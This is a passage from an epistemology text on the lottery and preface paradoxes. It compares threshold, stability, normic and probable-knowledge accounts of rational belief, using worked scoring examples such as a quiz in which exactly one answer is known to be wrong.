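The two cases differ in what the person can know. A careful author who has read a treaty can know the date on it, and she may know many of her book's other claims. But until the organisers announce the result, Ruth does not know that ticket 7 has lost, although this is more probable than any single claim in the book. It would be odd for her to say, "Ticket 7 has lost, but I don't know that it has." Yet on a model that rewards true beliefs and penalises false ones, she should believe this, as Siscoe points out in *Accuracy Across Doxastic Attitudes*. Siscoe also describes an alternative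 from Julien Dutant and Branden Fitelson, in which a belief earns points only if the person is in a position to know it. On their scoring, the author should still believe her claims and her preface, but Ruth should not believe that ticket 7 has lost.

Lara Buchak traces the difference to the kind of evidence. In an example that Genin discusses, a bus hits your parked car during the night. In one version, you know only that 90% of buses in the area are blue. In the other, half are blue, and a witness who is right 90% of the time says that a blue bus did it. Your credence that the bus was blue should be 0.9 in both versions, but Buchak thinks you may fully believe it only in the second. If she is right, high credence is not enough for belief, and Ruth should have no beliefs about individual tickets. The problem of the preface would remain, because the author's evidence for her claims consists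 of documents and testimony. But Buchak's view does raise a doubt about whether the author may believe the preface's claim that her book contains a mistake, since her evidence for it is mostly the track record of other books.

### Three principles in conflict

Three principles together produce the trouble:

- The threshold view: it is rational to believe a proposition exactly when one's rational credence in it is high enough.
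- Closure under conjunction: someone who may believe each of several propositions may also believe their conjunction, the single proposition that they are all true.
- Consistency: it is never rational to hold beliefs that cannot all be true.

The threshold view conflicts with consistency even without closure, since the author's 301 beliefs are inconsistent. With closure, she can also reach an explicit contradiction. She believes the first claim and the second, so she may believe that both are true. She can then add the third, and so on, until she believes that all 300 are true. But her preface commits her to believing that they are not all true, so she believes both a proposition and its negation, which hardly anyone thinks rational.

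Closure also conflicts directly with the threshold view, because it allows the author to believe that all 300 claims are true even though her credence in this is only 0.05.

### Giving up closure

Kyburg, Richard Foley and David Christensen keep the link between belief and probability and reject closure. They argue that small risks add up. Each of the author's 300 claims has a 1% chance of being false, which is low enough to ignore when she considers that claim alone, but there is a 95% chance that at least one of them is false.

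Kyburg accepts that the resulting beliefs are inconsistent, but only in what he calls a weak sense. Strong inconsistency means believing a single self-contradictory statement, such as that it is raining and not raining. The threshold view never permits this, because such a statement has a probability of 0. Weak inconsistency means having beliefs that together imply a contradiction, and Kyburg thinks that good scientific practice leads to it. A scientist can be confident that any given measurement is accurate to within three standard deviations. But if the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, the probability that at least one of a thousand measurements falls outside that range is about 0.93, and she often has no way to tell which measurement to reject.

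Most arguments have more than one premise, so giving up closure under conjunction makes their conclusions harder to justify. If Ruth believes that today is Friday and that the library closes at six on Fridays, she will want to conclude that it closes at six today. Without closure, the rationality of her two beliefs doesn't guarantee that this conclusion is rational. Kyburg responds with a theorem that if each of k premises has probability at least 1 − ε, their conjunction has probability at least 1 − kε. If Ruth's credence in each premise is 0.99, her credence in the conclusion should be at least 0.98, so she can usually rely on short arguments from very probable premises. Makinson reached a similar view in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), where he treats conjunction as a "lossy" rule and accepts that inconsistent beliefs can be rational.

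Lissia and Sprenger (2024), in *The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox*, object that this makes the rules for reasoning with beliefs depend on probabilities. People use full beliefs partly because precise credences are hard to obtain. If Ruth had to estimate probabilities whenever she combined two beliefs, having full beliefs would save her little effort. Kyburg can reply that she needs to estimate them only in long arguments, where people tend to go back and check their premises.

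Rejecting closure also undermines the seemingly undemanding bridge principle that nobody ought to believe some propositions while disbelieving what they jointly imply. The author violates it when she believes each claim and disbelieves their conjunction. According to Lissia and Sprenger, MacFarlane thinks the principle survives and the author is not quite as she ought to be, so she should look for more evidence until she finds the mistake. They reply that there may be no more evidence, since a historian may already have read every surviving source.

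### How large an inconsistent set must be

The threshold view permits inconsistent beliefs only in sets of a certain size. Any n beliefs are consistent if the person's credence in each is above (n − 1)/n. This follows from Field's limit on credences in an inconsistent set, and it also has a short direct proof:

1. If her credence in each belief is above (n − 1)/n, her credence that any given one is false is below 1/n.
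2. The probability that at least one is false cannot be greater than the sum of these n probabilities, which is below n × 1/n = 1.
3. So there is some positive probability that all n beliefs are true.
4. Inconsistent beliefs have no chance of all being true, so these beliefs are consistent.

The proof does not assume that the beliefs are probabilistically independent. The table applies it to several thresholds.

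| Credence needed for belief | Sets that must be consistent | Smallest possible inconsistent set |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Any 2 beliefs | 3 beliefs |
| Above 0.8 | Any 5 beliefs | 6 beliefs |
| Above 0.9 | Any 10 beliefs | 11 beliefs |
| Above 0.99 | Any 100 beliefs | 101 beliefs |
| Above 0.999 | Any 1,000 beliefs | 1,001 beliefs |

(Kyburg counts a credence equal to the threshold as high enough, so in his version each number in the last column is one lower.)

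The result limits the damage from giving up closure. With a threshold of 0.99, someone who reasons from at most a hundred of her beliefs at a time will never have inconsistent premises.

### A weaker requirement than consistency

If consistency is too demanding for large sets of beliefs, something else must explain what is wrong with small inconsistent ones. Easwaran and Fitelson propose instead that a person's beliefs are rational only if no alternative set would be at least as accurate in every possible case and more accurate in some. Someone who violates this requirement can work out, without further evidence, that switching to such an alternative would make her beliefs no less accurate and might make them more accurate.

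The search for Ann gives examples of sets that pass and sets that fail. Ann is in the museum, at the concert or somewhere else. As before, each true belief earns R points and each false one loses W. The table compares two inconsistent sets of three beliefs with having no beliefs about where she is.

| Beliefs | Score wherever Ann is | With R = 1, W = 1.5 | With R = 1, W = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is in the museum or at the concert; she is not in the museum; she is not at the concert | 2R − W | 0.5 | −7 |
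| She is in the museum; she is at the concert; she is somewhere else | R − 2W | −2 | −17 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second set fails for both values of W, because having no beliefs is better wherever Ann is. The first set also fails when W is 9, but it passes when W is 1.5, provided the searcher also believes that Ann is in one of the three places, a trivial belief that is certain to earn R.

To see why it passes, suppose that Ann is equally likely to be in each place. Each belief in the first set then has a probability of 2/3, above the threshold of 1.5/(1 + 1.5) = 0.6. A belief that names a single place has a probability of only 1/3. So the first set, together with the trivial belief, has the highest possible average score over the three places. An alternative that scored at least as well in every place and better in one would have a higher average, so none exists.

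Probable beliefs can also conflict at thresholds above 0.6, though it takes more of them. With W = 9, Ruth can believe of each ticket in an eleven-ticket lottery that it has lost. Exactly ten of these beliefs are true, so they score 10 − 9 = 1 whichever ticket has won, while having no beliefs about the tickets would score 0.

The requirement is stricter than consistency in one respect. Suppose Ruth believes that the library closes at six but doesn't believe that it closes at five or six. Her beliefs are consistent, but if she believed the second claim instead of the first, her score would be higher if the library closes at five and the same otherwise. So the requirement implies that people should believe whatever follows from any single belief they hold. Harman's objection about clutter then applies again, though a defender can treat the requirement as a standard for evaluating beliefs rather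 than as advice.

Siscoe reports a rival proposal by Hewson, who compares sets of beliefs only in the cases that the beliefs leave open. The author's beliefs cannot all be true, so they leave no case open and are not permissible on this proposal. Hewson's version brings back consistency and closure, but it assumes that a person rules out every case in which any of her beliefs is false. The author will deny this, because she thinks it very likely that one of her beliefs is false.

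### Keeping consistency

The simplest way to keep consistency and closure is to raise the threshold to 1. If Ruth is certain of each of several propositions, she should also be certain that all of them are true, so no risk builds up. But people are certain of very little. Genin discusses the belief that Millard Fillmore was the thirteenth president of the United States. Someone can fully believe this and still sensibly refuse a bet that would pay her a dollar if it is true and cost her a million if it is false. If her credence were 1, she should accept. In the standard theory of how credences change, a credence of 1 also never falls in response to evidence that the person thought possible, so such evidence could never lead her to give up a belief.

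John Pollock and Sharon Ryan keep a threshold below 1 but add exceptions. For Pollock, a high credence is a reason to believe a proposition, but this reason is defeated if the proposition belongs to an inconsistent set whose members all have credences above the threshold. Ryan's exception is broader and applies whenever a proposition belongs to a set whose members are all above the threshold but whose conjunction is below it. Both exceptions stop Ruth from believing that any particular ticket has lost.

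Unfortunately, they also stop her from believing almost anything else, as Kevin Korb showed. Suppose Ruth has a credence of 0.95 that the library owns a copy of *Hamlet*, and the threshold is 0.9. For each ticket in the lottery, consider this proposition:

Either the library does not own *Hamlet*, or this ticket has lost.

Each of these 1,000 propositions is at least as probable as the claim that the ticket it mentions has lost, so Ruth's credence in each is at least 0.999. If the library owns *Hamlet* and all 1,000 propositions are true, then every ticket has lost, which is impossible. The belief about *Hamlet* therefore belongs to an inconsistent set of very probable propositions, and both exceptions apply to it. The same construction works for any proposition that Ruth is not certain of.

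Counting only sets in which every member contributes to the inconsistency would not exclude Korb's set, which already meets that condition. If the library does not own *Hamlet*, all 1,000 propositions are true. If it does and ticket 7 has won, the other 999 are true. So removing any one member of the set makes the rest consistent.

Other repairs avoid this result but are arbitrary. Ruth could go through the tickets in order and believe that each one has lost, unless this would make her beliefs inconsistent. She would then believe that tickets 1 to 999 have lost and that ticket 1,000 has won, although its chance of winning is 0.001. If she had started at the other end, she would believe that ticket 1 had won. Keith Lehrer's rule avoids this in a fair lottery by allowing her to believe a proposition only if it is more probable than any competitor. But Kyburg points out that if the tickets had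 slightly different chances, Ruth could eliminate them one by one, starting with the least likely, until she believed that the last had won.

### Leitgeb's stability theory

Hannes Leitgeb keeps all three principles, though his threshold can vary with the context. On his theory, a person believes a proposition if and only if her credence in it is stably high. That is, her credence would stay above some fixed level, at least one half, whichever proposition she learned from among those she does not already disbelieve.

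Suppose Ruth again has a credence of 0.7 that the library closes at six, 0.25 that it closes at five and 0.05 that it closes at some other time. She can believe that it closes at six, because anything she could learn that is compatible with this belief would at most rule out some of the other times, so her credence would never fall below 0.7. Leitgeb proves that stable beliefs are consistent and closed under conjunction, unless the person believes an outright contradiction. He also proves that they satisfy a version of the threshold view in which the threshold is the person's credence in the strongest proposition she believes (0.7 for Ruth).

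Ruth cannot believe that ticket 1 has lost. If she learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2, her credence that ticket 1 had lost would drop to 0.5. The same applies to every ticket, so she has no beliefs about individual tickets that could conflict with her belief that one has won. Lissia and Sprenger explain that in the preface case, Leitgeb's author believes none of her claims individually, only that a certain number of them are true, perhaps at least 290 of the 300. They find this unsatisfactory, and it does seem strange that a historian who has checked a date in the archives would not believe it because she has also made 299 other claims.

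The theory also has a motivation apart from these paradoxes. If the threshold for belief is fixed at 0.9, Ruth believes that the library closes at five or six, since her credence in this is 0.95. Now she learns that it does not close at six. This is consistent with everything she believes, but her credence that it closes at five or six falls to 0.25/0.30 ≈ 0.83, so she must give up that belief. She has violated Preservation, the principle of belief revision that requires people to keep their beliefs when they learn something consistent with them. Leitgeb proves that anyone who follows the AGM rules and believes only what is more likely than not must have stable beliefs. But Ruth's change of mind seems reasonable, because most of her confidence in "five or six" came from her confidence in six, which she has just learned is wrong.

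The main drawback of the theory is that what a person may believe depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If Ruth distinguishes only between ticket 1 winning and some other ticket winning, she can believe that ticket 1 has lost. But she could not then learn that the winner was ticket 1 or ticket 2, because her division does not separate ticket 2 from the other tickets.

Dividing the possibilities more finely can force an agent to give up a sensible belief. Suppose Ruth starts to wonder which of ten members of staff will lock up, and thinks each equally likely whatever the closing time. The probability that the library closes at six and Omar locks up is 0.07. If she learned that either this is true or the library does not close at six, her credence that it closes at six would fall to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.3) ≈ 0.19. Her belief is therefore no longer stable, and she must give it up, even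 though she has learned nothing new about when the library closes.

The theory can also lead to severe scepticism where the evidence is good. Genin describes an example by Kevin Kelly and Hanti Lin in which a doctor examines a patient called Job. Her credence that he will survive exactly one month is 1/2, exactly two months 1/4, exactly three months 1/8, and so on, so she is more than 99.9% confident that he will not live beyond a year. Suppose she believes that he will survive at most twelve months. If she learned that he would survive at least twelve, her credence that he would survive at most twelve would fall to 1/2, which is too low for belief. The same argument applies to any other limit, so she can believe nothing about how long he will live except what she already takes for granted. Yet if her credence in one month were slightly higher and her credence in three months lower by the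 same amount, she could believe that he would survive at most two months.

Lin and Kelly's rule handles the doctor's case better. Under this rule, a person rules out an answer if another answer is more than a certain number of times as probable. If that number is 1,023, the doctor can rule out any survival time of eleven months or more, because one month is at least 1,024 times as probable. Her beliefs remain consistent and closed under conjunction, but the rule's results also depend on how she divides up the possible answers. In a fair lottery, the rule still allows no beliefs about which tickets have lost, because all the tickets are equally likely to win.

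### The preface without conjunction

Lissia and Sprenger prove that philosophers who give up closure must also give up modus ponens, the rule that allows someone who believes A and "if A, then B" to believe B. In their proof, "if A, then B" has its usual meaning in logic, so it is false only when A is true and B is false.

Suppose the book makes only three claims, C₁, C₂ and C₃. "They are not all true" is then logically equivalent to "if C₃, then if C₂, then not C₁". The author believes this because of her preface, and reasons as follows:

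1. She believes C₃, so she infers "if C₂, then not C₁".
2. She believes C₂, so she infers "not C₁".
3. But she also believes C₁.

She has reached a contradictory pair without combining any beliefs into a conjunction. With 300 claims, the same reasoning takes 299 steps, and each step lowers the probability of her conclusion. After 70 steps, she concludes that the first 230 claims are not all true, which has a probability of about 0.901. The next conclusion has a probability just below 0.9, so with that threshold she can no longer rely on modus ponens. If she continued to the end, she would conclude that the first claim was false, which has a probability of 0.01.

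This is not very surprising, because an inference from two premises carries the risk that either is false, whether or not anyone states their conjunction. But it makes a drawback of the threshold view clearer, since someone who rejects closure must restrict nearly all reasoning from several premises.

Lissia and Sprenger's remedy comes from the logic of obligation. They imagine a perfectionist historian whose therapist advises her to leave one deliberate mistake in her book. She ought to include a mistake somewhere, but she also ought to report each claim correctly. Some logicians allow a person to combine two obligations only if fulfilling both is permissible. Lissia and Sprenger similarly allow someone who believes A and believes B to infer "A and B" unless she already disbelieves it. They restrict modus ponens in the same way. The author can then combine her claims step by step, but she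 must stop before reaching a conjunction she disbelieves.

On this account, high credence is still sufficient for belief but no longer necessary. If the threshold is 0.9, the author may believe a conjunction with a probability well below 0.9 because she has inferred it from other beliefs. She must disbelieve it only if its probability is below 0.1. Lissia and Sprenger think it is reasonable to give up some evidential support for more power to reason.

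The trade-off looks worse when applied to a long book. They prove that, under their rules, a person whose beliefs include no contradictory pair must either believe or disbelieve every conjunction of her beliefs, and so cannot suspend judgement on any of them. The book's author believes the first claim and disbelieves that all 300 are true. So there must be some number k such that she believes that the first k claims are all true, but disbelieves that the first k + 1 are. The probabilities of these two beliefs are 0.99ᵏ and 1 − 0.99ᵏ⁺¹, which add up to less than 1.01. Whatever k is, she therefore has to believe something with a probability of about one half or less, when the sensible response would be to suspend judgement.

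The lottery produces a similar result. Lissia and Sprenger assume that Ruth's evidence there is purely statistical, and that she should not believe anything less likely than its negation. It follows that if she believes of each ticket that it has lost, she must believe that the winner is among the first 501 tickets, although her credence in this is only 0.501. They accept this consequence because they think beliefs based on statistics alone should favour whatever is more likely. But anyone who thinks a credence of 0.6 is too low for belief will find it hard to accept.

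## Keeping beliefs when exactly one is known to be false

A defender of consistency can avoid the lottery and preface problems by rejecting some of the beliefs that cause them. Ruth need not believe that any particular ticket has lost, because her evidence is purely statistical. The author need not believe that her book contains mistakes, because her evidence is only that similar books have contained them. Smith thinks she can say that errors are possible, or even likely, without believing outright that there are any. He argues that a reviewer who declared that the book contains errors just because it is long and ambitious would be out of line unless the reviewer could identify one, and he sees no reason to judge the author differently.

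Dutant and Littlejohn (2023), in *What is rational belief?*, describe a case in which neither reply works. In Smith's version, a person takes a 100-question general knowledge quiz. Suppose this person is Ruth, who knows the topics well and believes all her answers, including that Sacramento is the capital of California and that the Houses of Lancaster and York fought each other in the Wars of the Roses. The quizmaster, whom she trusts completely, then tells her that exactly one answer is wrong, but not which.

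Ruth's evidence for her answers is what she has read and been taught, which is how people come to know most facts of this kind. She also has good evidence that one answer is wrong. Dutant and Littlejohn use a quizmaster instead of an author's modesty so that nobody can doubt she is convinced of the error. The case therefore combines the best-supported beliefs from the two older problems, which are the individual claims in the preface and the certainty in the lottery that one claim is false.

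### Three options and their scores

Ruth can drop all her answers, drop some of them, or keep them all while also believing the quizmaster. If she drops them all, she must stop believing that Sacramento is the capital of California because she made one mistake somewhere in a long quiz, which seems an overreaction. If she drops only some, she would need to choose which by comparing her evidence for 100 answers and working out which of them support each other. Smith thinks nobody could do this on the spot, so a quick choice would be arbitrary. If she keeps them all, she has 101 beliefs that she knows cannot all be true.

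The scoring model from the discussion of suspended judgement can illustrate what is at stake. As before, let a true belief earn 1 point and a false one lose 9. Suppose also that each answer is equally likely to be the wrong one. Each then has a probability of 0.99, and believing it has an expected score of

0.99 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.9.

Believing the quizmaster earns 1 point for certain. If Ruth keeps k answers, her expected total is therefore 1 + 0.9k.

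| What Ruth believes | Expected score | Are her beliefs consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| The quizmaster and all 100 answers | 91 | No |
| The quizmaster and 99 answers | 90.1 | Yes |
| The quizmaster and 10 answers | 10 | Yes |
| Only the quizmaster | 1 | Yes |

If she keeps all 101 answers, she scores 91 whichever one is wrong, because 100 are true and one is false. If she drops one at random, she has about a 1% chance of removing the mistake and scoring 100, and about a 99% chance of losing a true belief and scoring 90, for an average of about 90.1.

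Ruth loses only 0.9 points by dropping one answer to make her beliefs consistent, but her remaining beliefs then imply that the dropped answer is wrong. Suppose it is the answer that Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. Ruth still believes that her other 99 answers are right and that exactly one of the 100 is wrong. These beliefs imply that Curie was not the first, which has a probability of only 0.01. If Ruth accepts this conclusion, her expected score changes by 0.01 − 0.99 × 9 = −8.9, leaving her with 81.2. If she refuses to accept it, her beliefs are consistent but she cannot safely reason from them.

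She could instead keep so few answers that everything they imply, together with the quizmaster's report, has a probability of at least 0.9. Suppose she keeps k answers:

1. Her beliefs imply that all k answers are right, so the mistake is among the other 100 − k.
2. The probability of this is (100 − k)/100.
3. It is at least 0.9 only if k is 10 or less.
4. Anything else that follows from her beliefs also follows from the claim that the mistake is among the other 100 − k, so it is at least as probable.

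To be consistent in this stronger way, Ruth would have to drop at least 90 answers, each 99% likely to be right. Her expected score would then be at most 10.

These numbers illustrate the model but do not settle what Ruth should do, because they depend on setting the penalty at 9 and assuming that every answer is equally likely to be wrong. The model gives the same score of 91 to someone who believes of each ticket in a 100-ticket lottery that it has lost, and also believes that one ticket has won. Anyone who thinks Ruth may keep her quiz answers but should not hold these lottery beliefs needs a reason the model does not provide.

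### Five expected errors and one known error

Littlejohn argues for keeping all the beliefs by comparing two stages of a similar case. Suppose Ruth receives 100 letters from trustworthy relatives, each reporting a different death. Her credence in each report is 0.95, so she should expect about five to be wrong. She can still rationally believe each one, unless sceptics are right. A reliable source then tells her that exactly one letter is mistaken. Her credence in each report can now rise to 0.99.

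Littlejohn thinks that if she could rationally believe the letters when she expected five errors, she can hardly be required to stop when she learns that there is only one. Each belief is now more likely to be true. In the scoring model, her expected score from the 100 letters rises from 100 × (0.95 − 0.05 × 9) = 50 to 90.

The argument is stronger if the letters are probabilistically independent. The chance that all of them are correct is then 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so Ruth was already more than 99% confident that at least one was mistaken. She mainly learned from the source that there is only one error, which is a strange reason to give up any of her beliefs.

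Someone might reply that expecting errors is different in kind from believing outright that there is one. Dutant and Littlejohn test this reply with a choice between three situations. You and nine friends have each taken a quiz with 200 questions:

- You keep all your answers, knowing that exactly one is wrong.
- You keep all your answers, knowing that nine of the ten of you made ten mistakes each and that the other made none.
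- You are in the second situation, but you suspend judgement on all your answers.

In the second situation, the expected number of mistakes is nine, since there is a nine in ten chance that you made ten. Dutant and Littlejohn think you would prefer one known mistake to nine expected ones, and would prefer keeping your answers with nine expected mistakes to suspending judgement on them all. If so, and if your preferences are transitive, you should prefer keeping beliefs that include one known mistake to suspending judgement. Under the same scoring as before, you get 190 points in the first situation, an expected 191 − 81 = 110 in the second, and 0 in the third.

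Smith, in *The Hardest Paradox for Closure*, rejects the claim that news of exactly one error is good news. He considers Francesco Praolini's version of the case, in which an omniscient referee tells an author that her book contains exactly one false claim. Smith accepts closure under conjunction, so on his view the author was justified before the report in believing that her book had no errors, which makes the report bad news. The reply is consistent, but it would also mean that Ruth was justified in believing that all 100 letters were correct, when the probability of that was 0.006. Smith himself considers a similar result about the preface a serious drawback.

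Littlejohn's view also limits how much error an agent can tolerate. Dutant and Littlejohn imagine two equally reliable people who each answer one question and then learn that exactly one of them did not know the answer. Both should suspend judgement, because each now has only an even chance of having known. The size of the set matters here, as it does on the threshold view. At a threshold of 0.9, Ruth could keep all her answers to a quiz with more than ten questions, but not to one with five. The argument for keeping 100 answers therefore does not support keeping a contradictory pair.

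### Probable knowledge

Littlejohn does not want these arguments to justify beliefs about lottery tickets, so he cannot rely on probability alone. He points out that a person can hope or fear that something has happened without believing that it has, but being pleased or upset about it requires belief. If Aunt Agnes writes that Uncle Vic has died, it is reasonable to believe her and to grieve.

Blame works in a similar way. Suppose Agnes writes that she saw Vic attack a prison guard. It may be reasonable to believe this and to blame him. Suppose instead that there is no letter, but Vic was one of 1,000 prisoners in the yard when all but one attacked the guard. The probability that he took part is 0.999, which may well be higher than the probability that Agnes is right. Yet most philosophers who discuss such cases think blaming him would be unreasonable. Littlejohn concludes that the state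 that makes grief or blame reasonable requires more than a high credence.

Dutant and Littlejohn propose that it is rational to believe something if and only if it is sufficiently likely, given one's information, that one can know it. They reason that believing something without knowing it is bad, and that failing to believe something one could know is also bad, though no worse. A rational person believes when the expected badness of believing is no greater than that of the alternatives. She must therefore be more likely than not to know, but she need not be certain.

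This rules out beliefs that particular lottery tickets have lost, since such beliefs are not knowledge. But each of her quiz answers is very likely knowledge. Learning that she has made only one mistake makes this even more likely, so she may keep all 100.

Smith doubts that this explains as much as it seems to. Some philosophers have thought that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. If Ruth keeps all her answers, she will believe the wrong one just as firmly as the others. On this requirement she may no longer know any of them, and probable knowledge would then be a reason against keeping them. Smith himself rejects the requirement. He objects that it is no easier to settle whether she still knows her answers than whether she is still justified in believing them.

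A different difficulty concerns how certain knowledge must be. Littlejohn thinks that Ruth can know what each of the 99 correct letters reports while also knowing that one letter is mistaken. *Rational Inconsistency Against Infallibilism* combines this with the view that a person knows something only if its probability on her evidence is 1. Suppose that letter 100, which reports Alice's death, is the mistaken one:

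1. Ruth knows that the other 99 reports are true, so each has a probability of 1.
2. She also knows that one of the 100 is false, so this has a probability of 1 too.
3. If several propositions each have a probability of 1, so does their conjunction.
4. The conjunction implies that Alice is not dead, so the probability that she is dead is 0.

Ruth has no more reason to doubt the false letter than any other, so it is absurd that its probability should be 0. It would be even stranger if she could rationally believe it anyway. Littlejohn can avoid the problem by holding that people can know things that are less than certain on their evidence, or by giving up the claim that Ruth knows what all 99 correct letters report. The argument gives us a reason to doubt his account of knowledge, but it does not show that Ruth should stop believing the letters.

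### Normality and defeat

Smith's own normic theory of justification requires consistency. On this theory, a person has justification for believing a proposition if it is true in all the most normal possible worlds in which her evidence holds. A situation is abnormal if it would require a special explanation, not if it is merely infrequent. For example, if a wall looks red but isn't, there must be some reason, such as a hidden red lamp. But if ticket 72 wins a fair lottery, no special explanation is needed, because some ticket had to win.

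This is how Smith answers the two older problems. Ruth has no justification for believing that ticket 72 has lost, because it wins in some of the most normal worlds. The author has no justification for believing that her book contains a mistake, because she checked every claim and they could all be true without anything abnormal having happened. The theory also guarantees consistency. Every proposition a person is justified in believing is true in the most normal worlds, so there is at least one world in which they are all true.

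In the quiz, each wrong answer would need an explanation, such as a misprint in a book Ruth once read. The quizmaster could not easily be wrong either. Once he has spoken, she knows that something abnormal has happened, and she cannot still be justified in all 101 beliefs. Smith decides which of them lose their justification by using a principle he calls differential defeat. Under this principle, a person who learns that at least one of several justified propositions is false loses justification only for the least justified of them.

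Smith illustrates the principle with a guest at a drinks reception who tells a famous primatologist three things. The guest read in an encyclopaedia that bonobos can recognise themselves in a mirror, and in a newspaper that Madagascar once had lemurs larger than humans. He heard in conversation that the Barbary macaque is the only Old World monkey without a tail. The primatologist tells him that something he said is wrong, but someone leads her away before she can explain. Smith thinks the guest can keep the first two beliefs and give up only the one about the macaque.

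The normic theory explains why. Suppose the macaque claim would need the least explanation if it were false, the lemur claim more, and the bonobo claim the most. Then in the most normal worlds where at least one claim is false, only the macaque claim is false. So the guest is still justified in believing the other two. This resembles the ranking by entrenchment in belief revision, which led Ruth to give up the closing time she had read in an old leaflet.

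The quizmaster is more specific, saying that exactly one answer is wrong. Suppose Ruth's answers to questions 6 and 23 are among her least certain, but she has strong reason to think that they are either both right or both wrong. Neither is then a good candidate for the only mistake, so she can remain justified in both while losing justification for an answer that initially had better support.

The case is harder when all the answers have equal and independent support, because Ruth then loses justification for every one of them. Littlejohn and Dutant (2020), in *Justification, Knowledge, and Normality*, press this point with an eye test. A patient identifies a long series of letters and numbers, all of which look perfectly clear, and the doctor tells her that she made one mistake. If the normic theory implies that only some of her beliefs are unjustified, the difference seems to depend on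 facts she could not detect. If it implies that all of them are unjustified, it seems far too sceptical.

Smith accepts giving up all the beliefs when their support really is equal, and tries to make this more plausible with the example of a row of cereal boxes. Before learning anything unusual, a shopper is justified in believing that each box contains cereal. If she then learns that one of them is empty, Smith thinks she is no longer justified in believing this of any particular box until she picks it up. He also compares the case to a lottery. If someone wrote 100 equally supported claims on slips of paper and exactly one was false, believing any one claim would be like believing that a particular ticket had lost.

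The comparison is persuasive about the odds but less so about the evidence. Reading, memory or eyesight supports the claims on the slips, while the only evidence about each lottery ticket is the number of tickets. Differential defeat also has the odd result that, if one belief has slightly better support than 99 equal ones, the person keeps that belief and loses justification for all the rest. Smith replies that degrees of justification may come in substantial steps, which could rule out such slight differences, but he admits this may not fully answer the worry.

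### A belief that outlasts its justification

Smith nevertheless agrees that Ruth may rationally keep all 100 answers. He can say this because he distinguishes justified from rational beliefs. A belief is justified only if the person's evidence supports it in the right way. Keeping it can be rational if the person has no better option.

He supports the distinction with a puzzle about two men, one who always tells the truth and one who always lies. A friend tells Ruth that the man on the right is the truth-teller. She then hears someone ask him how the other man would reply if asked whether he was the truth-teller. He answers that the other man would say "No".

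Only the liar could give this answer. Either man would claim to be the truth-teller if asked, so a truth-teller would report that the other man would say "Yes", while a liar would misreport it as "No". So Ruth's evidence now implies that her friend was wrong, and she has lost her justification for believing him. But until she has had time to work this out, she could give up the belief only on a hunch, and it is rational for her to keep it. Smith calls this opaque defeat, which occurs when new information has removed the justification for a belief but the person cannot yet see that it has.

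If consistency is required, Ruth can see at once that some of her beliefs in the quiz have lost their justification, but she cannot see which ones. If she drops all of them, or a random selection, she will almost certainly give up beliefs that are still justified. Even if she dropped exactly the right ones, it would be by luck. Smith says that people have a duty not to hold unjustified beliefs, but also duties not to abandon justified beliefs and not to give up any belief for a bad reason. Keeping all the answers violates the first duty, while the other options violate the rest. He sees no reason why the first should always take priority.

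This permits Ruth to keep her answers only while she finds out which to give up. Smith borrows Julia Staffel's distinction between terminal attitudes, which a person reaches at the end of her reasoning, and transitional ones, which she holds while still reasoning. On his view, the quizmaster's report turns Ruth's answers from terminal beliefs into transitional ones. On Littlejohn's view, her answers can become even more settled, because they are now more likely to be knowledge.

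Even if all of Ruth's answers have equal and independent support, Smith lets her keep them, because she is unlikely to be able to tell. If she correctly worked out that they did, he says, she would have to give them all up. He thinks this would almost never happen with a quiz on 100 different topics, since new evidence would probably reach her before she finished. But it could happen with the eye test, where the patient might notice that every letter looked equally clear. In that case, Smith and Littlejohn disagree about what the patient should believe, and not only about how settled her beliefs should be. Smith's view seems harder to accept here, because a patient who understood her evidence better would have to give up a long list of beliefs that are almost all true.

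### Beliefs and convictions

Smith has also compared holding inconsistent beliefs with convicting people in court. In a case of his that Littlejohn quotes, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot. The till shows that one of them paid, but there is no receipt. The police arrest Joe, and the only evidence against him is that he is one of the 100, of whom 99 are thieves. Smith argues that a court may not convict Joe, because it would then be allowed to convict each of the others on the same evidence. He considers convicting all 100 while knowing that one is innocent "tantamount to deliberately convicting an innocent person".

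If belief works in the same way, Ruth should not believe all 100 answers when she knows that one is wrong. But there are two possible objections to convicting in the example. The evidence against Joe is purely statistical, which many people would consider a reason not to convict him even if he were the only person on trial. The court would also know that it was convicting an innocent person. Only the second objection has a parallel in Ruth's case, because her evidence for each answer is not merely statistical.

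A fairer comparison would have strong individual evidence against everyone. Smith reports such an example from Littlejohn and Dutant. A judge has convicted many people over her career, each on strong evidence, and a reliable source then tells her that one of them is innocent. It would be hard to justify releasing them all, and releasing a few at random would be no better. This supports keeping a set of beliefs that contains an unidentified error, and suggests that the looters seem different mainly because the evidence against them is statistical.

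Smith grants that knowing a particular person is innocent differs from knowing only that someone in a group is, but doubts that the difference matters morally. Littlejohn replies that it does matter on views that compare individuals' complaints without adding them together. In an example adapted from Michael Otsuka, people can destroy a deadly comet with a missile, in which case Bob will certainly lose an arm, or with a laser, which will kill one unknown person out of 40 million Californians. Each Californian faces only a 1 in 40 million chance of death from the laser, so if only individual complaints count, Bob's is the strongest and they should use the laser.

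Many people will find that conclusion repugnant, and Littlejohn says he is describing the moral view, not endorsing it. He thinks the corresponding view about belief is more plausible. Many epistemologists hold that whether to believe a proposition depends on how likely that belief is to be true or to be knowledge, and that a gain elsewhere cannot make up for poor prospects. If they are right, the fact that a collection contains an error matters only if it makes a particular belief too likely to be false or to fall short of knowledge. Each of Ruth's answers still has only a 1% chance of being wrong.

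The courtroom is also an imperfect model because a wrongful conviction harms someone, while Ruth's false answer may harm nobody. The person wrongly convicted has a complaint against the court, however careful it was. The judge therefore has a stronger reason to reopen her cases than Ruth has to check her quiz, even if neither should reverse everything at once.

### Whether Ruth should keep looking

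Smith and Littlejohn agree that Ruth may keep her answers for now, but disagree about how satisfied she should be with them. Smith thinks she would be "unduly complacent" if she felt no wish to restore consistency. On his account, she will violate some duty whatever she does, so he expects her to feel some regret about keeping all the answers. On Littlejohn's account, she has nothing to regret. Smith thinks his own account better fits how people would feel in her position.

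Most people would probably want to know which answer was wrong, but this does not show that their beliefs had lost their justification. Under the scoring model, Ruth also has a reason to find the mistake, because her score would rise from 91 to 100 if she dropped the wrong answer, and to 101 if she also learned the right one. So someone who thinks all her answers are justified can still advise her to look for the error.

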